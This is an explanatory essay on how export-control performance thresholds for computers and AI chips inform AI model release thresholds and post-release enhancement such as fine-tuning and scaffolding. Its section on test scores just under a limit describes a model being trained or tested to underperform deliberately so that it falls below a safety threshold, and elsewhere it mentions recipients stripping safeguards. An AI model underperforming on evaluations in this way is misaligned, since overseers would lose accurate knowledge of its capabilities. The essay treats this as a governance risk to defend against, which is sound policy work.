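# What capability-threshold export controls teach about post-release enhancement of AI models

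## What a performance threshold measures, and what happens to a model after release

A performance threshold is a value on a stated measure above which a product requires permission or triggers duties. Governments set such thresholds in export rules for computers and other goods with both civilian and military uses. AI developers set comparable limits for their own models and consult them when deciding on a release. In both fields, somebody measures the product before handing it over, and recipients can later make it do more. For AI models, *post-release enhancement* means any change by a recipient that increases what a released model can do.

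### How an export license works

An export control requires a seller to get government permission before certain goods, software or technical knowledge leave the country. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, runs the system for goods with both civilian and military uses. The exporter has to work out whether a sale needs a license, which depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use (BIS, 2020; see also Code of Federal Regulations, 2019).

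To find out whether a product needs a license, the exporter looks it up on the Commerce Control List, which describes controlled items by their technical characteristics and gives each a classification number. A chart of countries then shows whether an item with that number needs a license for a given destination, so the same machine may need a license for one country but not another. Products that are not on the list can usually be exported without a license, though even a cheap consumer good can need one if the buyer is in an embargoed country, appears on a list of prohibited recipients or plans a forbidden use.

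If the sale needs a license, the exporter applies for one, and officials from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State can review the application. Each department recommends approving it, denying it or returning it without action, and disagreements go to higher levels through a dispute procedure. An approval can carry conditions. Officials may investigate the buyer before granting the license and verify the use of the goods after shipment. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes these steps and checks.

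### The five choices in a threshold rule

Whoever writes a threshold rule makes five choices. They pick a measure, such as operations per second or a test score, and set a limit on it. They decide whether one unit is a single machine or a group of machines working together. They choose which configuration to test, such as the product as shipped or its *maximum configuration*, the most powerful form a buyer could build it up to. They also set the date of the test. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) gives the 1992 US limit for computers as 195 million theoretical operations per second. An exporter who knew only that number could not tell whether to add up the performance of two linked machines, or whether to count the empty slots where a buyer might later put more processors.

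What a threshold catches depends on the unit tested, its configuration, and the date of the test. Suppose a country requires a license for any pump that moves more than 100 liters of water a minute. Inspectors test each pump separately, with the motor it is sold with, on the day it leaves the factory. A manufacturer's pump moves 80 liters a minute and passes. The buyer later fits a stronger motor, which raises the flow to 110 liters, and then connects a second pump with the same modification to the same pipe, for a total of 220. The manufacturer then publishes a new control program that runs the motors 10 percent faster, and the pair moves 242 liters a minute. None of this breaks the rule, because the stronger motor was not part of the tested configuration, the second pump counts as a separate unit, and the new program came out after the test.

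The choice of measure and limit can also leave some products uncontrolled. If the government was worried about water pressure, a limit on liters did not address that. A limit of 60 liters would have covered this pump when it left the factory, but it would also have covered many garden pumps.

A threshold for an AI model involves the same choices. The measure might be the share of a set of hacking tasks that the model completes. The unit might be one attempt or a thousand, and the configuration might be the model alone or the model with a web browser. The date is normally before release.

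### Testing a model and releasing it

An AI model is a program that learned its behavior from data. Its *weights* are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. In a capability test before release, testers give the model tasks from an area of concern, such as cyberattacks or work with dangerous pathogens. They compare the results with a level at which the developer has promised to add safeguards or delay the release. That level can be a number or a description in words.

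*Elicitation* is testers' effort to bring out a model's best performance. It takes time, and outside evaluators often get little. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) says that when access is short, elicitation is shallow because evaluators cannot design robust tests or build proper software around the model, and they have little confidence in what they find. A low score can therefore come from a weak model or from a hurried test.

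The form of release determines what recipients can do next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes seven degrees of access, from a model that nobody outside the company can use to one whose weights, training data and code anyone may download and alter. Four of them show the range.

| Form of release | What the recipient can change | What the developer can still do |
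|---|---|---|
| Hosted application, such as a chatbot | The questions and material given to the model | Monitor use, change filters, close accounts, withdraw the model |
| Hosted model that the recipient's own software can call | Also the software around the model | The same |
| Hosted model with a training service | Also the model's behavior, through further training | The same |
| Open weights | The weights, the safeguards and everything around them | Publish a new version, which recipients may ignore |

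A *hosted model* stays on its developer's or a cloud company's computers, and people use it over a network. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the controls the developer keeps, up to shutting the system down. In June 2026, the US company Anthropic took two hosted models offline under a government export order, ABC News reported in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Anthropic had restored access by July 1, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026).

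An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says such models come with "no undo button", because a website can take down its copy but the copies on other people's machines remain. A developer can release a hosted model's weights later but cannot recall them afterward. Recipients train the model further, remove its safeguards, compress it, merge it with other models and upload the results, which other people then modify in turn. The developer does not learn of most of these changes, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) concludes that an evaluation of the original model does not transfer to its derivatives.

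Developers can also limit access to approved users or widen it in stages, as the Chinese company Z.AI did with its model GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. The company then gave broader access over the network, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This account comes from *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors include Z.AI staff.

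### What recipients can add

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a trained model on new data or tasks. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on its archive of X-ray images to improve how well the model reads scans.

A *tool* is a separate program that a model can call. A model that makes mistakes in long sums can send those sums to a calculator.

*Scaffolding* is software around a model that plans steps, keeps notes, calls tools and feeds results back. To plan a family holiday, the scaffolding would prompt the model to list what to book. It would also store the dates and budget, send the model's searches to a travel site and return the prices to the model for the next step. Some writers, including Bengio and colleagues, count tools as part of the scaffolding.

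*Inference compute* is the computation used to run a model rather than train it. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A model that answered immediately proposed a sugar cube. A model that first wrote out its reasoning, which took more computation, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before answering coffee bean.

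*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) classifies 48 ways of changing a trained model, partly by what each technique changes and how long the change lasts. Fine-tuning alters the weights, and the alteration persists. An instruction or a retrieved document only adds to the model's input, and its effect ends with the request unless a company builds it into a standing setup. An inspector who compared a model's weights with those of the tested original would therefore detect fine-tuning but miss scaffolding.

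*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed measuring such changes by their *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. If a model with a browser scores as well as a browserless model trained with five times the computation, the gain is 5. Most of the enhancements surveyed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. The fine-tuning they required typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01 percent. At the paper's figure of about $50 million for the computation used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, fine-tuning would typically cost less than $500,000, and sometimes less than $5,000, excluding wages.

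Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single estimate of the gains. An enhancement that yields a gain of 5 in arithmetic may yield none in chemistry. Enhancements can also raise running costs, in some cases a hundredfold. The low cost of entry is a more reliable finding, and it matters more for policy because it lets many people who could never afford to train a leading model enhance one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) drew on the same review when it suggested that policy may need to anticipate enhancements made after the initial training.

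*Reachable capability* is the highest performance that a recipient with a stated budget, skill and amount of time could get from a released model. Suppose a model's measured capability is three tax forms completed correctly out of ten in the developer's test. A small accounting firm with one programmer, $2,000 and a month might raise that to seven. A bank with a team of twenty and a year might raise it to nine. Seven and nine are both reachable capabilities of the same model, so any figure for reachable capability has to specify the recipient.

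Tse and colleagues sort recipients into four tiers: ordinary users who rely on ready-made tricks, skilled developers with modest equipment, professional teams, and well-resourced actors with means comparable to those of the model's original developer. Open weights reach all four at once. The tiers also interact, since a strong team can strip a model's safeguards or add to its abilities and publish the result for ordinary users to download. The capability available to ordinary users may therefore end up being whatever the best-funded team willing to share has achieved.

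### Measured or reachable capability

Should a developer or regulator judge a release by the model's measured capability or by the capability it could reach through later enhancement? If recipients enhance the model past the threshold, who is responsible for the added capability?

Tse and colleagues would judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced recipient could get it to do through fine-tuning, and a hosted model as its provider deploys it, with safeguards and monitoring in place. An open-weight model would then cross a given danger threshold at a lower measured score. This reasoning is sound for open weights, but the division looks too simple for hosted models, because customers can add their own tools and scaffolding to a hosted model and can sometimes fine-tune it. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that training services can override the safeguards of hosted models. Davidson and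 colleagues suggest starting protective measures at a capability level below the one judged dangerous, to allow for later gains. This *safety margin* (their term is "safety buffer") would suit either form of release.

There are reasons to base a threshold on a model's measured performance rather than on what recipients could make it do. Other testers can repeat a measurement, but estimating reachable capability requires forecasting how much money, skill and patience unknown recipients will have. A regulator who always assumed the best-equipped recipient would hold back models that most people would use harmlessly, and would give up benefits that Bengio and colleagues describe, such as adapting models to minority languages and keeping sensitive data on one's own machines. Holding a model back also achieves little if recipients could reach the same capability with one that is already public.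 Bengio and colleagues call the added danger of a release its marginal risk, and they warn that small increases, each acceptable alone, can accumulate over successive releases.

Responsibility is also hard to assign. A *downstream modifier*, a person or company that changes a model someone else developed, may lack the means to test the improved model for danger, while the developer has those means but may never learn of the change. Bengio and colleagues find it unclear who should be accountable when somebody modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) argues that developers, cloud companies, business users and defenders control different choices and need different kinds of accountability, so the matter should not be treated as one dispute about openness.

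### Why export controls are a fair comparison

Export officials have dealt with products that improve after sale for decades, and the written record of their work is much longer than the record of decisions about releasing AI models. Western governments set up a committee to coordinate their restrictions on technology for the Soviet bloc in 1949, as McLoughlin and Fergusson recount, and a successor arrangement still maintained shared control lists when they wrote. *Mind the Gap* (2024) treats the US computer controls of the 1970s and the encryption controls of the 1990s as part of the history behind AI controls. The record also covers how officials apply the rules. In 2025 GAO reported that the Commerce Department did not give the other reviewing departments ready access to all the information about license applications, and that it had sometimes removed agreed license conditions without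 consulting them. Commerce replied that those conditions were redundant or conflicted with standard provisions.

The two fields also share a method. Agencies write export controls as thresholds and enforce them by licensing shipments, as *The LLM Mirage* (2026) observes, and limits on computing power for AI persist partly because they fit that system. The export record is therefore worth studying, but with caution, since officials may have chosen to regulate computation because they already knew how to measure it.

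Anyone who has a model's weights can copy the file, along with any improvements, at almost no cost, whereas a buyer who wants a second computer has to pay for it and a seller has to ship it. Encryption software posed a similar problem for export controls. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that US restrictions on strong encryption failed as the knowledge spread through academic publications and open-source programs, and that the government had largely dismantled them by 2000. It argues that the same problem is returning with open-weight models.

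## Setting the limit, and products built to fall just under it

Officials who restrict computer exports want to prevent certain uses, above all the design of weapons. They cannot see how a buyer will use a machine, so they regulate its calculating speed, which an exporter can work out from the specifications before shipping it. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston 1998) lists the uses that worried American officials in the 1990s. Fast computers let nuclear weapons designers simulate tests that would otherwise require a real explosion, and American engineers had relied on them for stealth aircraft, airborne lasers and rocket motors. Designers of cars and civil aircraft also used them.

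At first the United States controlled supercomputer exports without a fixed numerical threshold. Early supercomputers were large and few, and needed long-term support from their manufacturers, so a buyer could hardly acquire and run one in secret. By the late 1980s there were other ways to reach similar speeds, and American manufacturers were losing sales to European and Japanese competitors. According to Johnston, the manufacturers themselves lobbied for a precise definition of a supercomputer, hoping it would stop the Defense Department from interfering with trade in less powerful machines. Congress provided one in 1988.

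### Three measures of speed

For more than a decade, exporters rated computers in *MTOPS*, millions of theoretical operations per second. They started from the number of operations a processor could complete in a second under the best conditions. They then adjusted it for *word length*, the number of bits in each number the processor works on, by multiplying it by

L = 1/3 + (word length ÷ 96)

A 64-bit operation counted as one operation, a 32-bit operation as two thirds and a 16-bit operation as half. Exporters applied this weighting for every word length the processor could handle and used the highest result. If a machine had several processors, they added the results, with discounts.

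When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) replaced MTOPS, it explained that the measure overstated the performance of some cheap processors by up to a factor of two. Their makers had added multimedia instructions, which perform many short operations. Suppose a processor can do either one 64-bit operation or four 16-bit operations in the same time. The four short operations count as half each and add up to two, so the rating doubles although the processor is no better at scientific calculation. MTOPS also failed to distinguish machines built from mass-market processors from *vector* supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and did much better on some of the calculations that mattered for national security.

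In April 2006 BIS switched to *adjusted peak performance* (APP), which counted only 64-bit floating-point operations, the kind used in scientific work. Exporters took a machine's peak speed in trillions of these operations per second and multiplied it by 0.9 for vector processors or 0.3 for all others to get its APP in *weighted teraflops*. A vector machine with a peak of 2 trillion operations per second scored 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, and a non-vector machine with the same peak scored 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The limit was 0.75, so only the vector machine exceeded it.

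BIS described the 0.3 as a rough approximation based on how the two kinds of machine compared over a range of applications. Officials had also considered more rigorous formulas that included the speed of a computer's memory and internal connections. These raised problems of definition or needed more confidential data from manufacturers, so the government settled for a measure that exporters could easily calculate.

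AI developers mostly use short operations, 16 bits or fewer, which APP leaves out. For AI chips, BIS has used *total processing performance* (TPP) since 2023, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's H200 chip performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* (2026), so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. A chip that did twice as many 8-bit operations in the same time would have the same TPP. In 2006 BIS had treated short operations as a source of inflated ratings, but by 2023 officials feared a different use, one that relied on short operations, so the measure had to count them.

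### From 195 to 190,000

The limit changed much faster than the measure. In 1992 it was 195 MTOPS, and within a year it was restricting sales of workstations, the powerful desktop machines that engineers used. In autumn 1993 the Clinton administration announced that it would raise the definition of a supercomputer to 2,000 MTOPS. The Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS) raised it only to 1,500 in its rule, *Computers* (1994). The United States and Japan, its partner in the supercomputer controls, had so far agreed only to 1,500, and the United States was still negotiating for 2,000.

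| Date | Limit | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | Definition of a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | The same |
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones | Sales to countries such as China and Russia |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS, up from 85,000 | Sales to countries such as China, India and Russia |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | Sales to most countries |
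| Early 2020s | 70 weighted teraflops | The same general control on computers |

By GAO's count in 2002, presidents had revised the limits seven times since 1993 and raised them almost a thousandfold. The measure changed in 2006, so later figures are hard to compare with earlier ones. BIS converted some lesser limits by finding a chip at the old limit and applying the new formula to it. For example, the old limit of 6 MTOPS matched the Intel 386, a 1980s personal computer processor, and became 0.00001 weighted teraflops.

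GAO reported in 2002 that neither industry nor government still considered MTOPS a valid measure, but the Commerce Department replied that Congress would have to change the law before officials could drop it.

### The floor and the ceiling

The best-known answer to how officials should have chosen the limit came from a group around Seymour Goodman and Peter Wolcott, who studied which parts of a computer a government can keep from a determined buyer. In *High-Performance Computing*, Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994), including Russian co-authors, examined machines built from standard parts. Factories made the microprocessors in runs of 100,000 or more, and a smuggler could pack tens or hundreds of them in a suitcase. Intel's iPSC/860 supercomputer consisted almost entirely of such parts. The hardest component to obtain was a special chip that routed messages between the processors. The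 team considered the hardware "all but useless" without Intel's system-management software, which had taken the company hundreds of person-years to develop.

The Commerce and Defense departments then commissioned a study of where a limit could work. In *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) looked for a range between two levels of performance. Below the floor, computers are so widely available that a government cannot control them. The ceiling is the performance that the sensitive uses require. A limit below the floor burdens exporters without restricting access, and a limit above the ceiling allows the export of computers powerful enough for the sensitive uses. If the floor rises past the ceiling, no limit can work.

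According to the study's figures, given in a 1998 GAO review, exports of American computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already impossible to control in 1995, and exports of machines of up to 7,000 would be by 1997. Many of the US government's own national security applications ran at about 7,000 MTOPS, or at 10,000 and above. This left a range of roughly 7,000 to 10,000 in which to set a limit, and the limits of January 1996 largely followed these figures. Civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia could get machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a license, and buyers in a group of countries that raised less concern could get up to 10,000.

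The study used six features to judge whether a computer was controllable: its power, how easily an owner could upgrade it, its size, the number sold, the sales channels and the price of the cheapest version. It assumed that a model became uncontrollable after two years on the open market, because by then early buyers were replacing their machines and the manufacturer might no longer know where the old ones went. GAO found no empirical evidence behind these judgments. The study did not estimate the cost of control, and its figures for the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult ranged from 200 to several thousand. GAO's own inquiries suggested that countries such as China could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions.

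Nobody measured the ceiling properly either. The study covered only American military uses, because the government did not systematically collect data on what other countries used such computers for. The Energy Department finished a study of foreign nuclear programs in June 1998, two and a half years after the new limits took effect. It found that India and Pakistan might now make better use of machines in the range of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, because both had just gathered data from nuclear tests. That range lies below the floor, so no limit the framework would allow could have prevented some of the uses officials feared. A new nuclear state working on a simple weapon could do the work on personal computers.

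The 1996 limits also required a license for sales to military buyers in the more worrying countries starting at 2,000 MTOPS, far below the level described as uncontrollable in the study. Officials could not explain to GAO how they chose that number. The lower limit may have been justified, since a seller can refuse a known weapons laboratory even when the machine is common. But exporters had to find out who the buyer was, and in China, for example, they often could not tell a civilian customer from a military one.

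### Raising the limit on a forecast

The floor rises whenever manufacturers bring out faster machines, but the ceiling rises only if weapons designers take up more demanding calculations. A government that keeps raising its limit to match the market will therefore eventually pass the ceiling, and by 2002 the United States arguably had. A 2001 Energy Department report found that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be significantly useful to Chinese nuclear weapons designers. In January 2002 the president raised the limit for sales to China from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS.

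The law required the president to show Congress how widely such computers were available abroad, what military uses they had and how those uses would affect national security. GAO found that the president's justification covered only availability, and did so poorly. It included a prediction that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which came close to 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available by early 2002. The prediction came from the computer industry, whose lobbying group had asked for the increase. GAO contacted the ten manufacturers named in the justification and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server. Commerce had done no formal study of foreign availability, reasoning that industry had already made its case informally.

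Defense Department officials told GAO that the choice of 190,000 was "driven by the market" and by what the administration believed it could control. Computers at or below that level met 98 percent of the department's military computing needs.

Commerce defended its review as thorough, and the State Department argued that the gaps in the report did not matter much because foreign users could link smaller machines to reach the same performance. But a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 found that linked machines did not match a single powerful one.

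GAO was right about the quality of the evidence, but it is less clear that a lower limit would have kept much from China. In 2001 Commerce received 16 license applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15, including six for China. With so few applications, there was hardly a market yet for machines that powerful, so the industry probably had little to lose by waiting.

### Nvidia's chips for China

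In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restated the reasons a year later, saying that the Chinese government wanted such chips for AI models that would help it surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a license if its speed multiplied by bit length (a product BIS later named TPP) was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to each other, so slow connections make training less efficient.

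Nvidia's A100 chip reached both limits, with a product of 4,992 and a connection of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing speed but a connection of 400 gigabytes per second. For the Chinese version of its next chip, the H100, Nvidia cut the connection from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second and kept the full speed for AI calculations, which was more than three times the limit. Neither the A800 nor this second chip, the H800, needed a license under the new control, because both stayed below the connection limit.

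BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping connection speed from the test. A data-center chip now needed a license for China if its TPP was 4,800 or more. To stop buyers from reaching the same total with many smaller chips, BIS added lower limits that also depended on *performance density*, the TPP divided by the chip area. One of these limits started at a TPP of 2,400.

Nvidia responded with the H20, which Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes as specially designed to meet the US limits. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 2,368, just over 1 percent below 2,400. Nvidia also gave it faster memory than the H100. A chip running a finished model has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often matters more than processing speed, and TPP doesn't measure it. The H20 was weak for training models but good for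 running them. The Trump administration stopped its sale to China in April 2025 and allowed it again three months later.

The government then went much further. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and its competitor AMD could sell the MI325X, in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra. The H200's TPP is nearly seven times that of the H20. In the rule that followed, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for license applications covering such chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The conditions included independent tests in the United States of each product's performance and security.

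BIS evidently set the limit of 21,000 just above the TPP of a product it had already decided to allow, AMD's MI325X. AMD rates that chip at about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which makes a TPP of roughly 20,900. The limit was not based on any estimate of what a Chinese laboratory could do with such chips. Governments had set earlier limits in much the same way. The 190,000 MTOPS limit of 2002 matched the 32-processor Itanium server, and in December 2005 governments agreed on a limit of 0.04 weighted teraflops for computer software and technology after working out that a coming Itanium chip would score 0.0384. A limit mostly reflects what companies wanted to sell, whether governments set it to allow a product or manufacturers designed a product to fit under it.

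Few H200s were exported to China at first. The official in charge of US export controls told Congress in July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China was also restricting imports by licensing them case by case, and the first deliveries reached the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent in August, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Most of the chips that the United States allowed each company to buy had to stay outside mainland China.

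Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H20 and the H200, in its third quarter. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that on November 17 the company said it was no longer shipping them, although it had US approval. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that China had by then been refusing most H200 deliveries, apparently to build up demand for Chinese chips.

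BIS has meanwhile turned to chips that never enter China. A limit on shipments does not stop a Chinese company from renting time on chips in Malaysia, and BIS presented a new rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) as a way to stop this workaround. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license to supply advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide Chinese-owned companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, equivalent to about 758 H200s. Operators must add up the chips in linked data centers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The law firm already suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the computing they sell to Chinese-owned customers separate from the rest.

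### What DeepSeek did with the H800

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model it had trained on 2,048 H800s, the chips with the reduced connections. The company's technical report explains how its engineers dealt with this limitation.

V3 is a *mixture-of-experts* model. It contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each piece of text to only a few of them. This saves computation, since only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active at a time. But the experts sit on different chips, so the chips have to exchange a lot of data. DeepSeek reported that without countermeasures the exchange would have taken about as long as the calculation.

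Its engineers addressed the problem in several ways. They restricted each piece of text to experts on at most four machines. They wrote a schedule that let chips calculate on one batch of data while sending another, which removed most of the waiting. They programmed the data transfers themselves and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to handle them. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which sped up the calculation and reduced the data to send.

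DeepSeek gave the total as 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. V3 scored close to the leading American models of the time on many tests, and commentators took the figures as proof that the export controls had failed. DeepSeek had said in its report that the sum left out earlier research and experiments. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and its parent fund had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips and had spent well over $1 billion on servers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a supporter of the controls, argued the same month that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling steadily everywhere and that V3 was roughly in line with that trend. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

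The $5.6 million is a believable price for one training run, but a poor guide to the cost of becoming able to do one. V3 is mainly evidence against the 2022 limit on connection speed. DeepSeek's engineers made up for the slower connections with software they wrote themselves, although Goodman and his colleagues had thought software the hardest part of the system to acquire. They did not have to make up for slower processing, because the H800 had lost no processing speed that mattered for AI. On H20s, at the same efficiency, the run would have taken nearly 19 million chip-hours. Better software might have reduced that too, but V3 doesn't show by how much.

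### Test scores just under a limit

A published limit on what an AI model may do gives developers the same incentive. If a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that completes half of a set of hacking tasks, it has a reason to release one that completes 48 percent. Nvidia had to make its chips worse in some respect to get under the limit, but a model developer can get a lower score from an unchanged model by rushing the test, and an outsider would struggle to distinguish that from a real reduction in ability. The developer could also train the model to do badly on the kinds of task tested while leaving closely related abilities intact, much as the H20 lost processing speed and gained faster memory. Either way, the model would start just below the limit, and recipients could push it past the limit at little expense.

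Keeping the limit secret would stop developers from aiming just below it, but they could not tell in advance which products the government would block, as computer manufacturers complained in the 1980s. A better remedy is to keep the limit public, change the test tasks from one model to the next, and attach lighter duties to scores somewhat below the limit. BIS tried the last of these in 2023, when it allowed exporters to ship some chips in the band below 4,800 after notifying the government, but the H20 scored 32 points below the bottom of that band.

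## Upgrading a delivered computer and retraining a released model

In the 1990s, manufacturers sold many *multiprocessor* computers that customers could expand later. In the most common design, several ordinary processors shared one memory and one operating system. A customer could buy the machine with two processors and later fill its empty slots with boards carrying more. According to the U.S. House Select Committee's *Changing High Performance Computer Technology Is Making Export Control More Difficult*, the number of processors largely determined the speed and could range from two to about 128. An owner could therefore buy a computer under a license and later upgrade it beyond the licensed limit.

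The upgrade raised the machine's MTOPS rating more than its usefulness. The Select Committee noted that programs on parallel computers typically ran at 10 to 20 percent of the theoretical peak, partly because the processors had to wait for data from one another. A well-adapted program on a Cray vector supercomputer reached 80 to 90 percent. The MTOPS rating rose with every added board, even if the owner had no software that could use it.

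### Four processors or eight

The White House fact sheet *Export Controls on Computers* (February 2000) called mass-market processors "not controllable" because nearly every personal computer contained one and dealers sold them in huge numbers all over the world. But the processors still had to be assembled into a computer. Four were fairly easy to combine with standard parts, while eight competed more for the same memory and needed boards, supporting chips and an operating system made for that number.

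American agencies used this difference to justify their separate limits for military and civilian buyers in countries such as China.

| Announced | Military buyers | Civilian buyers |
|---|---|---|
| July 1999 | 6,500 MTOPS | 12,300 MTOPS |
| February 2000 | 12,500 MTOPS | 20,000 MTOPS |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | 28,000 MTOPS |

The reasoning was presumably that a weapons laboratory could get a four-processor machine anyway, so refusing to sell it one achieved nothing, but that it was still worth denying the laboratory an eight-processor machine while allowing a bank to buy one.

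In August 2000 the agencies dropped the distinction. In a second fact sheet under the same title, the White House explained that single processors, boards, chipsets and operating systems had improved and were now available worldwide, so going from four processors to eight was no longer a real obstacle. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) put the single limit of 28,000 MTOPS into force on October 13. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Revises Computer Export Control Regulations* pointed out that this more than doubled the permitted speed for military buyers.

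The new limit was roughly the rating of a machine with four Intel Itanium processors, according to IT World Canada's *U.S. government throws in towel on computer export limits*. Adding four more would have taken the machine to about twice the limit. The agencies did not report how many eight-processor machines were abroad or any test of how long an upgrade took, so their finding was a plausible judgment.

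They still regulated upgrades, however. Under the same October rule, from February 2001 exporters would need a license for any parts they knew would raise a delivered computer above 28,000 MTOPS. The government now assumed that buyers could upgrade the computers themselves, and it could only ask sellers to report what they knew.

### Rules written against upgrades

Officials judge a license application for an upgrade by the *final configuration*, meaning the whole machine with the new parts installed. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security, a customer has a computer rated at 0.70 weighted teraflops and orders another 0.50, so the exporter must write 1.2 on the application. The limit at the time was 0.75, so neither the old machine nor the addition would have exceeded it alone. The bureau gave a similar example in older guidance, which used MTOPS, with 69,000 installed and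 140,000 added, for a total of 209,000.

This rule stops a buyer from getting a large computer by splitting the order in two. The Export Administration Regulations' *Unique Application and Submission Requirements* also treat the parts much like a complete machine. To upgrade a high-performance computer in a country such as China, the buyer has to sign a security plan, just as for the original purchase. But the rule has no effect until somebody applies for a license. A dealer who sells boards from stock may not know which machine they are for, and an owner who moves processors from one computer to another has no reason to tell anyone.

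A separate control covered the boards themselves. A 2008 version of the Export Administration Regulations' *Category 4* listed "electronic assemblies" designed to combine processors so that the total exceeds the limit. Because the control depended on the board's design, the seller did not have to know what the customer already owned. A board rated at 0.18 could need a license if enough of them together would pass 0.75. The usual exemption for shipments worth up to $5,000 did not apply, so a buyer could not avoid the control by splitting an order into small shipments. The control did not cover the simplest upgrade, which was to add an ordinary processor to an empty socket.

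If the control had applied to every expandable computer, it would also have covered boards for small office servers. The regulations therefore exempted any board designed for a product family whose maximum configuration stays within the limit. For example, a manufacturer might make boards rated at 0.18 for two families of computers. One family has four slots, so its largest machine reaches 0.72 and its boards need no license. The other has eight slots, so its largest machine reaches 1.44 and its boards need a license.

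An official can check this in a catalog, since the slots, wiring and operating system fix the maximum. But the exemption works only as long as that maximum holds. If the manufacturer later releases a board rated at 0.20 for the four-slot family, the largest machine reaches 0.80. The new boards then lose the exemption, but thousands of customers may already own computers that could take them. Manufacturers also have a reason to design a family whose largest machine falls just under the limit, as Nvidia did with its H20 chip.

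None of these rules measured a computer by its maximum configuration when it was first sold. The machine in the official example was assessed at 0.70, although it could evidently be upgraded. The regulations do cover possible upgrades for the electronic controllers of machine tools. Applicants have to say whether the controller could accept boards or software that would lift it above the limit, whether it has been downgraded, and whether it could be upgraded again. Asking about upgrades before a sale is better than assessing only the current configuration, even if the seller who answers wants the license.

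### Training on examples

Anyone who has a released AI model's weights can train it further, even though a model has no expansion slots like a computer's. Training methods differ mainly in the data they need, so Afdideh and colleagues made data one of the six dimensions of their classification.

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model on examples of a task done properly. The training program gives the model the beginning of an example, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights to make the actual word more likely. It repeats this over the whole collection of examples, often several times.

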